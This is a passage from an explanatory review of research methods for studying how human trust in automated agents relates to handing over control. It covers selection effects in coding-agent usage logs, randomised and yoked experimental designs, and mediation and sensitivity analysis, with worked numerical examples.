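The gap between A and B grows from 10 points to 24, although they have the same agent and learn in the same way. A lagged model fitted to their data would correctly show that high trust precedes delegation and that delegation precedes rising trust. B's line is flat because B has had no chance to learn, but it could easily be mistaken for a fixed dislike of automation.

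Bad luck can have the same effect. If each round is a single attempt and A's first one fails, A's trust drops to three-quarters of 65%, or 49%. A then takes over and never finds out that the failure had only a one-in-five chance of happening.

The last column shows what happens if B can see the agent's unused choices and whether they would have worked. B's trust passes 60% after one round, and B hands over the task in the second. In the missile game, the screen could mark where the agent would have aimed and whether that shot would have hit. A coding tool could run tests on a change the programmer rejected. Showing the outcome is important because, if B saw only the agent's choices, B might judge them by whether they matched B's own, and an agent that was better than B would often look wrong. However, the display would take attention away from the task.

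The experiments provide some evidence of this problem. Operators who ran the pasteurisation plant by hand during a disturbance could not see that the automatic controllers might have coped, which may be why so few switched to them. They may also have been too busy to switch, or afraid to.

In the robot study, the more strongly people felt that they control what happens to them, the less they trusted the robot when only the operator could change modes (a correlation of −0.67). The correlation did not appear in the mixed-initiative group. Chiou and colleagues suggest that people with a strong sense of control don't learn what a robot can do because they won't hand control to it, but they find out when the robot takes control itself. This would explain the difference between the groups, but it rests on one correlation among ten people. It also requires that these people spent less time than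 others in the autonomous mode, and they didn't.

### Why coming first does not make something a cause

Suppose that the missiles start falling faster in one round of the game and stay fast in the next. The score drops, the player rates the agent lower at the end of the round, and in the next round the player steers more because the agent can't keep up. Performance changed first, then trust, then control. In a lagged model, trust would predict control even if the faster missiles caused both changes and the player would have taken over regardless of any change in trust.

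Learning and fatigue are harder to rule out because they change steadily throughout a session. In the mixed-initiative group, people's self-confidence rose from 3.75 to 4.5 over the five trials, more than their trust in the robot did. They repeated the same route, so they may have trusted the robot more because they had become better at using it. Tired people may leave more of the task to an agent late in a session without trusting it more.

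Researchers can reduce these problems by recording difficulty, varying the order of easy and hard rounds between people, and including the round number in the model. These adjustments only account for factors the researchers have measured. To account for the rest, they have to randomly assign something, such as which agent a person works with or who controls the task.

Measurement error can also create an apparent effect of trust. If the log records earlier control imprecisely, and people's trust ratings partly reflect how much control they have just given up, the ratings contain information about earlier control that is missing from the log. In the model, trust will then appear to affect behaviour that is really due to habit.

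### Coding agents and their experienced users

Usage logs cover far more people than any laboratory study. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people's use of its coding agent, Claude Code, changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any steps in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 do so in over 40%. Interruptions also become more common, rising from 5% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

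Anthropic thinks that experienced users have moved from approving every step the agent takes to watching it and stepping in when needed. This is plausible, and part of the change is almost automatic, because someone who approves each step can stop a bad one by refusing it and so has less reason to interrupt. Anthropic interprets the gradual rise in automatic approval as a steady build-up of trust, but acknowledges that some users may simply have changed a default setting that required approval, and that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

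The curves may also rise because different people make up each point. Imagine 100 new users. Eighty are cautious and approve automatically in 10% of their sessions, and 20 are bold and do so in 60%. The average is 20%. If all the bold users reach 750 sessions but only one in six of the cautious ones do, about 13 cautious and 20 bold users remain, and the average is

(13.3 × 10% + 20 × 60%) / 33.3 = 40%

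The rate has doubled although nobody has changed their behaviour.

Selection of this sort could well have affected Anthropic's data. The curve for automatic approval covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so reaching 750 sessions would have taken about five a day. The few people who use a tool that much probably differed from other users from the start. Anthropic could check for this by comparing the later sessions of people who reached 750 with those same people's first 50.

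Differences in skill and in the type of work also affect the comparison. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The agent took about 5 actions per prompt for users rated as novices and 12 for those rated as experts, or 2.4 times as many. After adjusting for the type and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with 9% more actions, or about 1.4 times as many over all four steps (1.09⁴). Much of the raw gap therefore came from the factors adjusted for.

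Over the same months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, so a rise in delegation could partly reflect easier or different tasks. Novices were more likely to abandon a session in trouble without having written any code (19%, compared with 5–7% for everyone else). If people who abandon sessions this way also tend to stop using the tool, later measurements will include fewer people for whom it worked badly.

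People can give up control by turning on automatic approval, but also by no longer reading what they approve. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Their trust may have grown with each harmless request, or they may have been tired or clicking out of habit. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker and less careful than the others from the start.

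Anthropic used these results to justify a new default. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its plans have run in a mode where software checks most actions instead of the user, unless the user has chosen otherwise. Approvals before and after that date are not comparable, because people who never changed the setting now hand over more control, whatever they think of the agent.

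## Randomising the agent, the person's trust or the division of control

If researchers assign agents to people at random, a person's skill or caution can't affect which agent they get, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance comes from the agent. Researchers can also randomise what people hear about the agent or how much of the task they control, but each of these experiments measures the effect of a different change.

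### The causal diagram

The relations between trust, control and performance form a diagram with one main line of arrows:

agent → trust → control → team performance → later trust

Three more arrows bypass parts of this line. The agent affects control directly, because the player has to correct poor aim whatever they think of the agent. It also affects team performance directly, through the missiles it hits. Control affects later trust, because people who never hand over the crosshair don't see what the agent can do with it. Skill, self-confidence, workload and stakes are outside the line, and each can influence trust, control and performance.

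When researchers randomly assign the agent, the person's trust or the division of control, nothing else can affect the variable they assign, but it can still affect the others. If they assign the agent, they can measure its total effect on trust, control and performance, but not how much of its effect on one comes through its effect on another. If they could assign trust, they could measure its effect on control. If they assign control, they can measure its effect on performance and later trust, but not whether trust makes people cede control, because people no longer choose how much control to cede.

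In the missile game, where the researchers assigned reliability, players trusted the 70% reliable agents about 4.9 points more than the 30% reliable agents and steered about 18 seconds less. Trust would account for 4.9 of those seconds if each point of trust cut steering by one second, and for all of them if each point cut it by 3.7 seconds. The difference between the agents fits both equally well.

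An agent may change what people do without detectably changing their trust. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* describes an experiment with assistants in a partly automated car, whose information was accurate either 100% or 67% of the time. When the assistant gave information only on demand, drivers complied with fewer of the less accurate assistant's requests to take over. When it explained what was happening and why without being asked, accuracy made no difference to compliance. The researchers found no change in drivers' trust ratings. The title refers to higher trust because they treat compliance as a measure of trust. In the causal diagram, the result looks more like the direct arrow from the agent to control, although the ratings may have missed a small change in trust.

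Researchers can also set the conditions of an experiment without assigning them at random. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) found in *How Can I Trust You?* that people in a driving simulator trusted an automated car less, took over more often and monitored it more when the driving was risky. But everyone did the low-risk drive first, so some of the change could come from experience or tiredness. Starting half of the drivers with the risky drive would have separated the effect of risk from the effects of experience and tiredness.

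### Changing trust while the agent stays the same

Researchers can't assign trust directly, but they can tell people different things about the same agent and check whether this affects how much people trust it.

In *Introduction Matters*, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) randomised trust by varying the introduction people received before a simulated drive. Half of the 40 people received an introduction meant to promote trust, and the other half received one meant to lower it. They then spent 17 minutes in a simulated car that drove itself along a highway, leaving them free to do another task. Three situations came up on the way. Taking over was optional in two of them, but in the other the car would crash unless the person took over.

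The introductions produced a medium-sized difference in trust ratings. The trust-promoted group looked less at the road and the instruments and more at the other task. In the emergency, they took control an average of 1.15 seconds later and came 0.93 seconds closer to a collision. Six of them crashed, while nobody in the other group did. With 20 people in each group, all six crashes would fall in the same group by chance only about 2% of the time.

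The introduction therefore affected safety, but perhaps not only through trust. FAAC's *Driver Research*, an article by a simulator company, describes how the two versions differed. The trust-lowering video had an extra scene in which a driver takes over, and the accompanying text described take-overs as possible at any time instead of unlikely. That group was also explicitly reminded that they were responsible for safety. They then practised taking over at short notice to avoid a disabled vehicle, while the other group practised on an empty road. The trust-lowered group had therefore practised for a situation much like the emergency that followed, and could have reacted faster even if they had trusted the car as much as the other group did.

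This problem affects any estimate of trust's effect from such an experiment. Suppose a positive introduction raises trust by 10 points out of 100 and makes people cede 5 percentage points more control. If the introduction works only through trust, each point of trust makes people cede another 0.5 percentage points. But if 3 of the 5 percentage points come from leaving out a reminder of responsibility, only 2 come from trust, and the effect of each point is 0.2. Economists call the assigned introduction an *instrument*, and this calculation is valid only if the instrument has no effect on the outcome except through trust.

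Accounts of the study also conflict on which group took control more often. According to its abstract, the trust-promoted group had 3.65 to 5 times higher odds of overruling the car in the optional situations. Realtime Technologies' *Human Factors Research* reports the opposite, with the trust-lowered group taking control 2.5 times as often. The second account fits the other results better, so the abstract may contain an error. Because the disputed figures are the study's most direct measure of the division of control, the experiment is stronger evidence about attention than about ceding control.

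A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same practice and the same instructions about responsibility, and vary only one sentence about how well the agent did in earlier tests. Researchers would need to look at people's first few decisions, because people soon judge the agent by their own experience as well as by what they were told. They would also have to tell participants the truth afterwards. Xie and colleagues came close to this design in their drone game, where calling the software a person raised trust without significantly increasing delegation.

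### An agent that shows its intentions

Another way to influence trust is to show people what the agent is about to do. *Trusting Artificial Agents* (Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian, 2023) tested this with 60 people in a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. A person and an agent each move a cook around a shared kitchen, fetching ingredients, filling pots and serving dishes. Everyone played 50 rounds of 50 seconds with the same agent, and half also saw the agent's intentions on screen.

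People who saw the intentions trusted the agent more and thought it had contributed more to the team, but their teams' scores were not significantly different (p = 0.37). Le Guillou and colleagues conclude that trust and delegation did not vary with team performance.

A person picked at random from the informed group would report more trust than one from the other group about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the paper's p-value of 0.028 suggests. The test statistic matches that value only if the test was one-sided, meaning that it looked for a difference in one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. A one-sided test is defensible because the researchers had predicted higher trust.

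Whether people delegated more control is even less certain. Delegation was inferred from the agent's rated contribution, and informed players also pressed fewer keys (p = 0.046). But they performed about as many of the actions that matter most, such as picking up an ingredient or serving a dish, as uninformed players did. They may have wasted fewer moves because they could see where the agent was going. If so, they kept the same share of the useful work and only felt that the agent was doing more.

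The scores fit this explanation. Players who rated the agent's contribution higher tended to score lower, and the researchers suggest that people did better by acting alone than by trying to coordinate with this agent. Giving the agent much more control should therefore have lowered the score, unless better coordination made up for the loss. Le Guillou and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with a more capable agent or in kitchens where the two cooks have to cooperate.

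They assigned information, which can improve coordination whether or not it changes trust. A version that displayed equally detailed but useless information, such as what the agent had done ten seconds earlier, would help separate the effect of knowing the agent's plans from the effect of having more on the screen.

### Setting the person's weight

Researchers can set the division of control themselves rather than rely on trust to change how much control people cede. In *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust* (Pan, Eden and colleagues, 2024), 24 people guided a robot arm along a curved path on a screen while tapping a rhythm with the other hand. The arm followed a weighted average of the person's command and the robot's, as in the blending formula given earlier. In the rounds the researchers analysed, the person's weight was either 0.8 or 0.2. Half of the participants began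 with the higher weight and half with the lower.

| | Person's weight 0.8 | Person's weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the path | 2.16 cm | 0.83 cm |
| Trust in the robot | lower | higher |
| Workload, by questionnaire | higher | lower |
| Errors in the rhythm, pupil measure | no clear difference | no clear difference |

People trusted the robot more when they had less control, but giving more weight to the robot's command also changed the result. The command was always the correct point on the path, so giving it more weight was almost bound to bring the arm closer to that point. The finding therefore doesn't show that losing control makes people trust a robot. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that people may have rated the robot higher because it performed better.

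The blending formula shows how much of the improvement was automatic. If the robot's command is perfect, the arm's error is the person's weight times the person's own error. An error of 2.16 cm at a weight of 0.8 therefore means people's own commands were off by 2.7 cm. At a weight of 0.2, the same commands would put the arm 0.54 cm off, but the measured error was 0.83 cm. The arm may have lagged slightly behind its commands. People may also have followed the path less carefully once their input counted for less. If that were the whole explanation, their own error would have grown to 4.2 cm. Recordings of the hand controller could show which happened.

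Trust and tracking error had a correlation of −0.56, but this figure pools data from the two weights, so much of it could come from the difference between them. A stronger test would add a robot that follows the path badly. If people still trusted this robot more when it had more control, even as the arm strayed further from the path, better performance couldn't explain the increase in trust.

Other experiments assign a way of sharing control but let the person decide part of the split. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes an experiment in which the same people drove manually, shared the steering with the car through forces on the wheel, and traded control with it. They never controlled the pedals, so they couldn't make one mode look safer by driving more slowly in it. Designs like this allow a fair comparison between modes, because the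 researchers assigned them, but not between drivers who took over often and drivers who took over rarely within one mode, because the drivers chose how often to take over.

### Involving people in an agent's plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (CHI 2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju assigned 248 people recruited online different kinds of control over a language-model agent. The agent first writes a plan in numbered steps and then turns each step into an action, such as a payment. Some people could edit the plan and others could not. Independently of this, some had to approve or correct each action, while for the others the agent acted by itself. This gave four groups of 60 to 64 people, who all did the same six simulated tasks in random order.

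The researchers rated plans from 1 to 5, where 5 meant the plan covered everything the task required. The table shows the average rating for the group that could not edit the plan and the two groups that could, and how often each group ended with a correct result.

| Task | Plan as written | Plan when editable | Correct: no involvement | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
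| Two currency transactions | 2.0 | 2.3, 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9, 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking | 3.0 | 2.7, 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm changes | 5.0 | 4.3, 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Return flights | 5.0 | 4.6, 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7, 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six | 3.8 | 3.6, 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

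Editing helped when the plan had a fault that people could repair. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one of them unless somebody split the step. On most other tasks, editing made the plan worse. Part of this result was inevitable, because a plan that already scores 5 can't improve.

Checking the actions helped mainly with the trip task, where the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. Averaged over the groups with and without editable plans, checking raised the share of correct results by about 4 percentage points, three of which came from the trip task. He and colleagues found no consistent benefit from letting people edit the plan or check the actions.

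People who could edit plans were less confident in the planning, and people who checked actions were less confident in the execution. Involvement also increased parts of the reported workload, including mental demand and frustration when people were involved in planning, and effort when they were involved in execution. General trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups.

The researchers had expected involvement to improve calibration. After seeing each plan, people said whether they trusted it to lead to a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted their trust as calibrated if they trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. On average, trust was calibrated about 50% of the time in every group. For the groups that couldn't edit plans, the share of people who trusted each plan can be calculated from these scores. It averaged 87% for both the three flawed plans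 and the three correct ones. People apparently trusted the agent about equally whatever it wrote, which produces a score of 50% when half of the plans are flawed.

A weakness of the score is that the researchers asked people about the outcome but marked their answers against the quality of the plan. Trusting the flawed plan for the credit card payment counted as miscalibrated, even though that plan led to a correct result 78% of the time when nobody intervened. Trusting the plan for the trip counted as calibrated because the plan was correct, even though it nearly always led to a wrong result. A separate score for trust in the execution, which used the actual result, averaged about 65% and did not differ significantly between groups either.

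The study also cannot separate the effect of risk from the effect of plan quality. All three tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier came with flawed plans, and all three safer ones came with correct plans.

One step in the analysis partly undid the random assignment. To study involvement in execution, He and colleagues left out the cases in which someone's edits had made the plan worse. Only groups that could edit the plan had such cases, so leaving them out makes those groups' results look better in any comparison with people who couldn't edit. It raises the share of correct results for people involved in both stages from 56% to 58%.

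The study also assigned people only the opportunity to take control. Seventeen of the 121 people who could edit plans never did, and 10 of the 124 who checked actions never changed one before it ran. The averages therefore measure the effect of offering people these controls, not the effect of a given share of control.

### Newer experiments with language-model agents

He and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model far weaker than today's agents. Even with plans rated 5, it produced wrong results in 235 of 717 cases, and in almost half of those it failed to produce a valid action. Current agents probably fail like this less often, so people would have fewer errors to fix and more correct work that they could make worse. The agents' remaining mistakes may also be harder to notice.

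There seems to be no direct replication with a current model. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes an experiment in which 13 people revised plans for teams of language-model agents. Each person used two systems, and about half started with each. People were supposed to revise the plan in both systems, so the experiment compares ways of involving them and can't show whether they should be involved.

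The closest larger experiment is by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*. They assigned 450 people to agents that wrote messages for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, which is newer than GPT-3.5-turbo but also no longer current. One version needed the person's approval for every message, another asked for approval only when it detected potentially sensitive information, and a third sent every message itself while the person watched. The researchers also varied how much of each person's information the agent could use, including things the person had said they didn't want the others to know.

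People trusted the agent that asked for approval only on sensitive messages roughly half a point more than the one that always asked. They also felt more in control of the selective agent, although they made fewer of the decisions, and were better at spotting leaks of private information. Full autonomy had no significant effect on trust, so trust did not rise or fall steadily with the amount of control people had. Having to approve every message may wear people out, while occasional requests may help them see which messages need checking.

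These comparisons appear to apply to agents that could access all of a person's information and so had the most to leak. The researchers also excluded 88 of 538 responses, partly because some people failed a check of whether they understood their condition. If one condition was harder to understand, the people who remained in it could differ from those in the other groups.

### When people would have chosen differently

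Assigning control prevents a person's trust from determining when they hand over, but an assigned handover may affect them differently from a chosen one. A person who chooses to hand over the steering has usually picked the moment, expects to take it back and feels responsible for the decision, none of which applies to someone who loses the steering on a schedule. They may watch the agent more closely because they didn't want to hand over, or less closely because they no longer feel responsible for the outcome. A forced handover can also show a reluctant person what the agent can do, which they would not have learned if left to choose.

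Letting people choose when to use automation makes its effects harder to isolate. In the driving experiment in *Driver Heterogeneity in Willingness to Give Control to Conditional Automation* (2023), people could hand over control to the car whenever they liked, and did so in 129 of 172 runs. They were least willing to do so in rain with light traffic, so any difference between runs with and without automation could partly reflect the driving conditions.

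Letting the system set the division of control doesn't make it random either. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) distinguishes *adaptable* automation, which people switch on and off themselves, from *adaptive* automation, which adjusts itself to the situation, the person's state or their performance. One argument for adaptive automation is that people judge their own performance and workload poorly. But a system that takes over when someone is struggling creates the same problem as the prompts in the study of Army aviators.

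Being able to choose what an agent automates also affects how people feel about it. In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025), 20 people tried an assistant that carried out tasks by itself and another that gave step-by-step guidance and let them decide which steps to automate. Eighteen felt more in control with the second assistant when using a spreadsheet program, and 16 did when using a design program. The second assistant also gave more detailed instructions, so the choice was not the only difference between the two.

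In a *yoked* design, researchers pair people up and randomly pick one of each pair to decide when to hand control to the agent and when to take it back. The other person gets the same tasks, with control changing at the same moments, but has no say in the changes. Both have the same control share, so a difference in their trust or score must come from something else, such as being able to choose.

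Adding a third person, who gets the same total amount of control at random moments, shows how much good timing matters. Suppose players who hit 50% of missiles alone work with an agent that hits 70%, and steer for 40% of the targets. With random timing, the mixture formula predicts 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 70% = 62%. If the yoked partners score 66% and the choosers 70%, then 4 percentage points come from timing that works for anyone. The other 4 come from choosing, through the motivation of being in charge and the ability to react to one's own situation.

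Yoking tends to exaggerate the value of being in charge, because the schedule suits the chooser. If the chooser takes over to save a city and the partner has already lost that city, the partner gets control at a useless moment. The problem is serious in real-time games and with coding agents, where an early decision changes what happens later. It is smaller in tasks made up of separate cases, such as X-ray images, because what happens with one image doesn't change the next.

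Another solution is to combine free and forced control in one experiment. Everyone first says whether they would rather delegate or steer. A coin toss then decides whether they get to choose, and a second coin toss assigns control to those who don't. These invented scores show what the researchers can learn:

| | Forced to delegate | Forced to steer | Free to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who prefer to delegate | 70% | 58% | 72% (all delegate) |
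| People who prefer to steer | 60% | 64% | 66% (all steer) |

Among people who could choose, those who delegated scored 6 points higher than those who steered. The forced groups show that delegating raises scores by 12 points for people who like to delegate and lowers them by 4 for the others. If the two kinds of people are equally common, delegating raises scores by 4 points on average. People who got their preferred option also scored 2 points higher when they had chosen it themselves. Researchers would need the forced groups to find that delegating hurts some people, and would also need the free-choice group to find the benefit of choosing.

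This design needs many participants because it splits them into six cells. It also can't remove the effect of disappointment. Some of the 12 points might come from people who wanted to delegate and made less effort when they had to steer. Researchers with fewer participants can give each person free and forced rounds in random order, but must then allow for what people learn about the agent in the forced rounds.

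### Comparing the designs

| What researchers assign | What they can conclude | What remains confounded |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reliability or predictability | Its total effect on trust, control and performance | How far each of the three acts on the others |
| What people hear about the same agent | The effect of the description, and of trust if the description works only through trust | Changes in vigilance, practice or sense of responsibility |
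| What the agent shows about its intentions | The effect of the information | Better coordination and higher trust |
| A fixed weight or control share | The effect of that share on performance and later trust | For trust, the effects of control and of better results; for both, the loss of choice |
| Permission to edit, approve or take over | The effect of offering control | How much control people use, and why |
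| Another person's schedule (yoking) | The effect of choosing, at the same control share | The motivation of being in charge and how well the schedule fits |
| Free or forced control, after asking for preferences | The effect of control for people with each preference, and the effect of choosing | Disappointment among people who don't get their preference |

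## Testing whether trust carries the effect of the agent's performance

Players may leave more of the aiming to a more reliable agent because they trust it or because it gives them less to correct. Assigning agents at random doesn't show which reason applies. *Mediation analysis* is meant to measure how much of an effect passes through a third variable, called the *mediator*, which here is trust. Researchers need only add a trust rating to an ordinary experiment, which may be one reason the method is popular. Bullock and Green note in *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* (2021) that nearly every issue of a leading journal of social or personality psychology includes a mediation analysis.

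### Dividing the effect

The method uses two regressions:

trust = i₁ + a·agent + error

control ceded = i₂ + c′·agent + b·trust + error

Here "agent" is 0 for the less reliable agent and 1 for the more reliable one, and i₁ and i₂ are intercepts. The coefficient a is the difference in trust between the two groups. The coefficient b is how much more control people cede for each extra point of trust when they have the same agent. Their product, a·b, is the *indirect effect*, the part of the total effect that passes through trust. The *direct effect*, c′, is the rest of the total effect.

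In a hypothetical version of the missile game, 200 people each play with a randomly assigned agent. They rate their trust in it from 1 to 7 after a practice round, and in the next round the software logs how much of the aiming they leave to it.

| | 30% agent | 70% agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust | 3.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 points |
| Control ceded | 50% | 74% | 24 percentage points |

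Among players with the same agent, each extra point of trust goes with ceding 6 more percentage points of control. The indirect effect is therefore 1.5 × 6 = 9 percentage points, and the direct effect is the total effect minus this, 24 − 9 = 15. Trust appears to carry a little over a third of the total effect, which researchers call partial mediation.

*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) defines the indirect effect as the change in how much control a player would cede if they kept the 70% agent but their trust dropped to what it would have been with the 30% agent. Nobody can observe a player in that state, so the estimate always depends on assumptions.

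Imai and colleagues show that researchers can look for mediation without first finding a total effect of the agent, because an indirect effect can exist even when a direct effect in the opposite direction cancels it out. Many researchers look for mediation only if they first find a total effect.

### What the studies found

In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2015) had 44 people do a flight-simulation task while responding to a warning system. Everyone used the system at both 90% and 60% reliability. For some people its errors were mostly false alarms, and for others mostly missed hazards. Trust partly mediated the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system. It did not mediate the effect of reliability on reaction time, or any effect of the type of error.

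The researchers collected the trust ratings halfway through the session so that trust would be measured before the behaviour it was meant to explain. Chancey's 2013 thesis on the same experiment, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, explains that they did this because several recent studies that took account of this order had failed to confirm that trust was a mediator. But participants had already used the system for half the session by then, so an early habit of agreeing with it could lead someone both to rate it highly and to keep agreeing with it.

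A larger experiment by the same group suggests that mediation depends on the kind of decision. Chancey, Bliss and colleagues (2017), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, gave 88 people similar tasks and put half of them in a high-risk group. More false alarms made people less willing to act on alarms, and trust mediated this effect. More missed hazards made people less willing to rely on the system's silence, but the evidence was against trust mediating this effect. Chancey and colleagues argue that trust mediates only when people face an obvious choice and something is at risk. People have to decide how to respond to an alarm, but they can go along with silence without deciding anything.

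The evidence on risk is less convincing. The researchers asked separately about trust in the system's performance, in how it works and in its purpose. Trust in its purpose mediated the effect of false alarms on acting on alarms, and trust in how it works mediated their effect on relying on silence. Both results appeared only in the high-risk group. Three kinds of trust, two behaviours and two risk groups make 12 possible indirect effects, so some could appear significant by chance. Finding a significant effect in one group but not the other also doesn't establish that the groups differ. Chancey's (2016) dissertation on this experiment, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence*, also tests whether the three kinds of trust affect one another in sequence, starting with trust in performance.

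Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*, also found that trust significantly mediated the effect of reliability on reliance. Their 32 participants supervised a swarm of drones that searched for targets and recommended which ones to collect. The researchers varied how reliable the recommendations were and compared each person's behavior across the reliability levels. When the recommendations were more reliable, people accepted more of the good ones but rejected fewer of the bad ones. So even if trust carries the effect on reliance, it may not always improve decisions.

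Cain (2016), in *Trust and Complacency in Cyber Security*, found that trust did not mediate the effect of a detection system's reliability on complacency. In the study, 101 students looked for attacks in a computer network's log files with the help of a system that was either 97.25% or 60% reliable. Cain measured complacency by how few log entries the students opened to check. In standardised units, the more reliable system raised complacency by 0.46 in total and by 0.44 after adjusting for trust. The coefficient from reliability to trust was −0.28 and the one from trust to complacency was −0.07, so the indirect effect was (−0.28) × (−0.07) = 0.02.

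The coefficient of −0.28 suggests that students trusted the better system less. Cain argues that students with the worse system developed more trust because they spent more time on the task. A scoring error seems more likely. Cain used the Jian checklist, whose 12 items add up to at least 12, but the published totals range from 5 to 35, which is exactly the possible range for the checklist's five distrust items. If the trust score is a distrust score, students trusted the better system more, as one would expect. Both coefficients then change sign, so the indirect effect is still 0.02.

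*"Good Enough" Agents* (Rodriguez, 2023) also describes trust as a mediator, but its results don't show that trust carried the effect of reliability. In an online game, 104 people each chased a fast target with two software teammates. Rodriguez made the teammates less reliable by having them veer off course more often. Trust ratings did not differ between the two levels of reliability, and the final statistical model has no path from reliability to trust, so a and the indirect effect are both zero.

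Rodriguez did find that people who trusted their teammates more were more aware of where everyone was, and that more aware people caught the target more often. These results came from an exploratory search through 46 models, and the game had no measure of reliance because players could not hand over control. The manipulation also backfired. Teams caught the target more often with the less reliable teammates (3.87 times per round against 3.50), apparently because veering off course helped one of them intercept the target.

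Trust can predict reliance without mediating the effects of an agent's behaviour. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with conversational AI, people who thought the AI was more competent relied on it more (standardised coefficient 0.21, p = 0.04). But the experiment found no evidence that trust mediated the effects of the AI's warmth or its use of context. Mediation would also have required these features to change how competent people thought the AI was.

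### How one omitted factor can imitate mediation

The positive findings all depend on the assumption that, among people with the same agent, nothing unmeasured affects both trust and reliance. Randomly assigning the agent doesn't guarantee this. Researchers observed trust but didn't assign it, so b, the estimated effect of trust on reliance, is an ordinary correlation between the two, both of which people either brought to the experiment or developed during it.

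Suppose that in the invented missile game, trust has no effect on how much control players give the agent. Half the players are technology enthusiasts and half are wary of technology. The enthusiasts give higher trust ratings, and they also give the agent more control because they enjoy watching it work.

| | 30% agent: wary | 30% agent: enthusiasts | 70% agent: wary | 70% agent: enthusiasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
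| Average trust | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Control ceded | 40% | 60% | 64% | 84% |

Each agent's averages are the same as before. If trust has a standard deviation of one point among players with the same agent, the slope b is also the same. Enthusiasts and wary players differ from the average by 0.6 points of trust and 10 percentage points of control, so the slope is 0.6 × 10 / 1² = 6. The analysis again gives an indirect effect of 9, although the true figure is zero. If control ceded has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points among players with the same agent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.7 to 13.3. The result would look significant, and a larger sample would narrow the interval around 9.

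*Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid* (Simonsohn, 2022) explains why the direct effect is wrong as well. In the missile game, the argument would apply to two players who both rate their trust at 4.25, one with the 30% agent and one with the 70% agent. That rating is high for the 30% agent and low for the 70% agent, so the first player is probably inclined to trust agents and the second is probably wary of them. Comparing players with equal trust therefore tends to match trusting players who have the poor agent with wary players who have the good one. This makes the good agent's direct effect look like 15 percentage points when it is 24. In data that Simonsohn simulated, mediation analysis attributed an entire effect to a mediator that carried none of it.

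Random error in the trust ratings can also bias the estimate in the other direction. If it accounts for 30% of the variation in ratings among players with the same agent, b is 30% too small. A measured slope of 6 would then correspond to a true slope of about 8.6, and the indirect effect would be about 13 percentage points instead of 9. Researchers who find no mediation may therefore have measured trust too imprecisely to detect it.

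### How strong the factor would have to be

Defenders of mediation analysis can reply that an omitted factor matters only if it is strong enough, and that researchers can calculate how strong. This is called *sensitivity analysis*. Imai and colleagues use the correlation between the errors in the two regressions, ρ, which shows how far unmeasured factors push trust and reliance in the same direction. For any value of ρ,

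indirect effect = a·(s_control / s_trust)·[r − ρ·√((1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²))]

where r is the correlation between trust and control ceded among players with the same agent, and the two s terms are their standard deviations in those groups. In the example, a is 1.5, the standard deviations are 20 and 1, and r is 0.30.

| ρ | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect effect (percentage points) | 14.8 | 9.0 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 0 | −3.5 |

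The indirect effect disappears when ρ equals r. Researchers can judge whether a factor could be that strong by calculating ρ², which is the share of the leftover variation in trust that the factor explains, multiplied by the same share for control. Enthusiasm explains 36% for trust and 25% for control, so ρ² is 0.36 × 0.25 = 0.09 and ρ is 0.30. Self-confidence was a weaker influence in Patton's last experiment, where its correlation of −0.28 with use of the aid corresponds to 8% of the variation. A factor that explained only 8% of the variation in control could not remove the indirect effect in this example, even if it determined trust completely, because ρ² would be at most 0.08.

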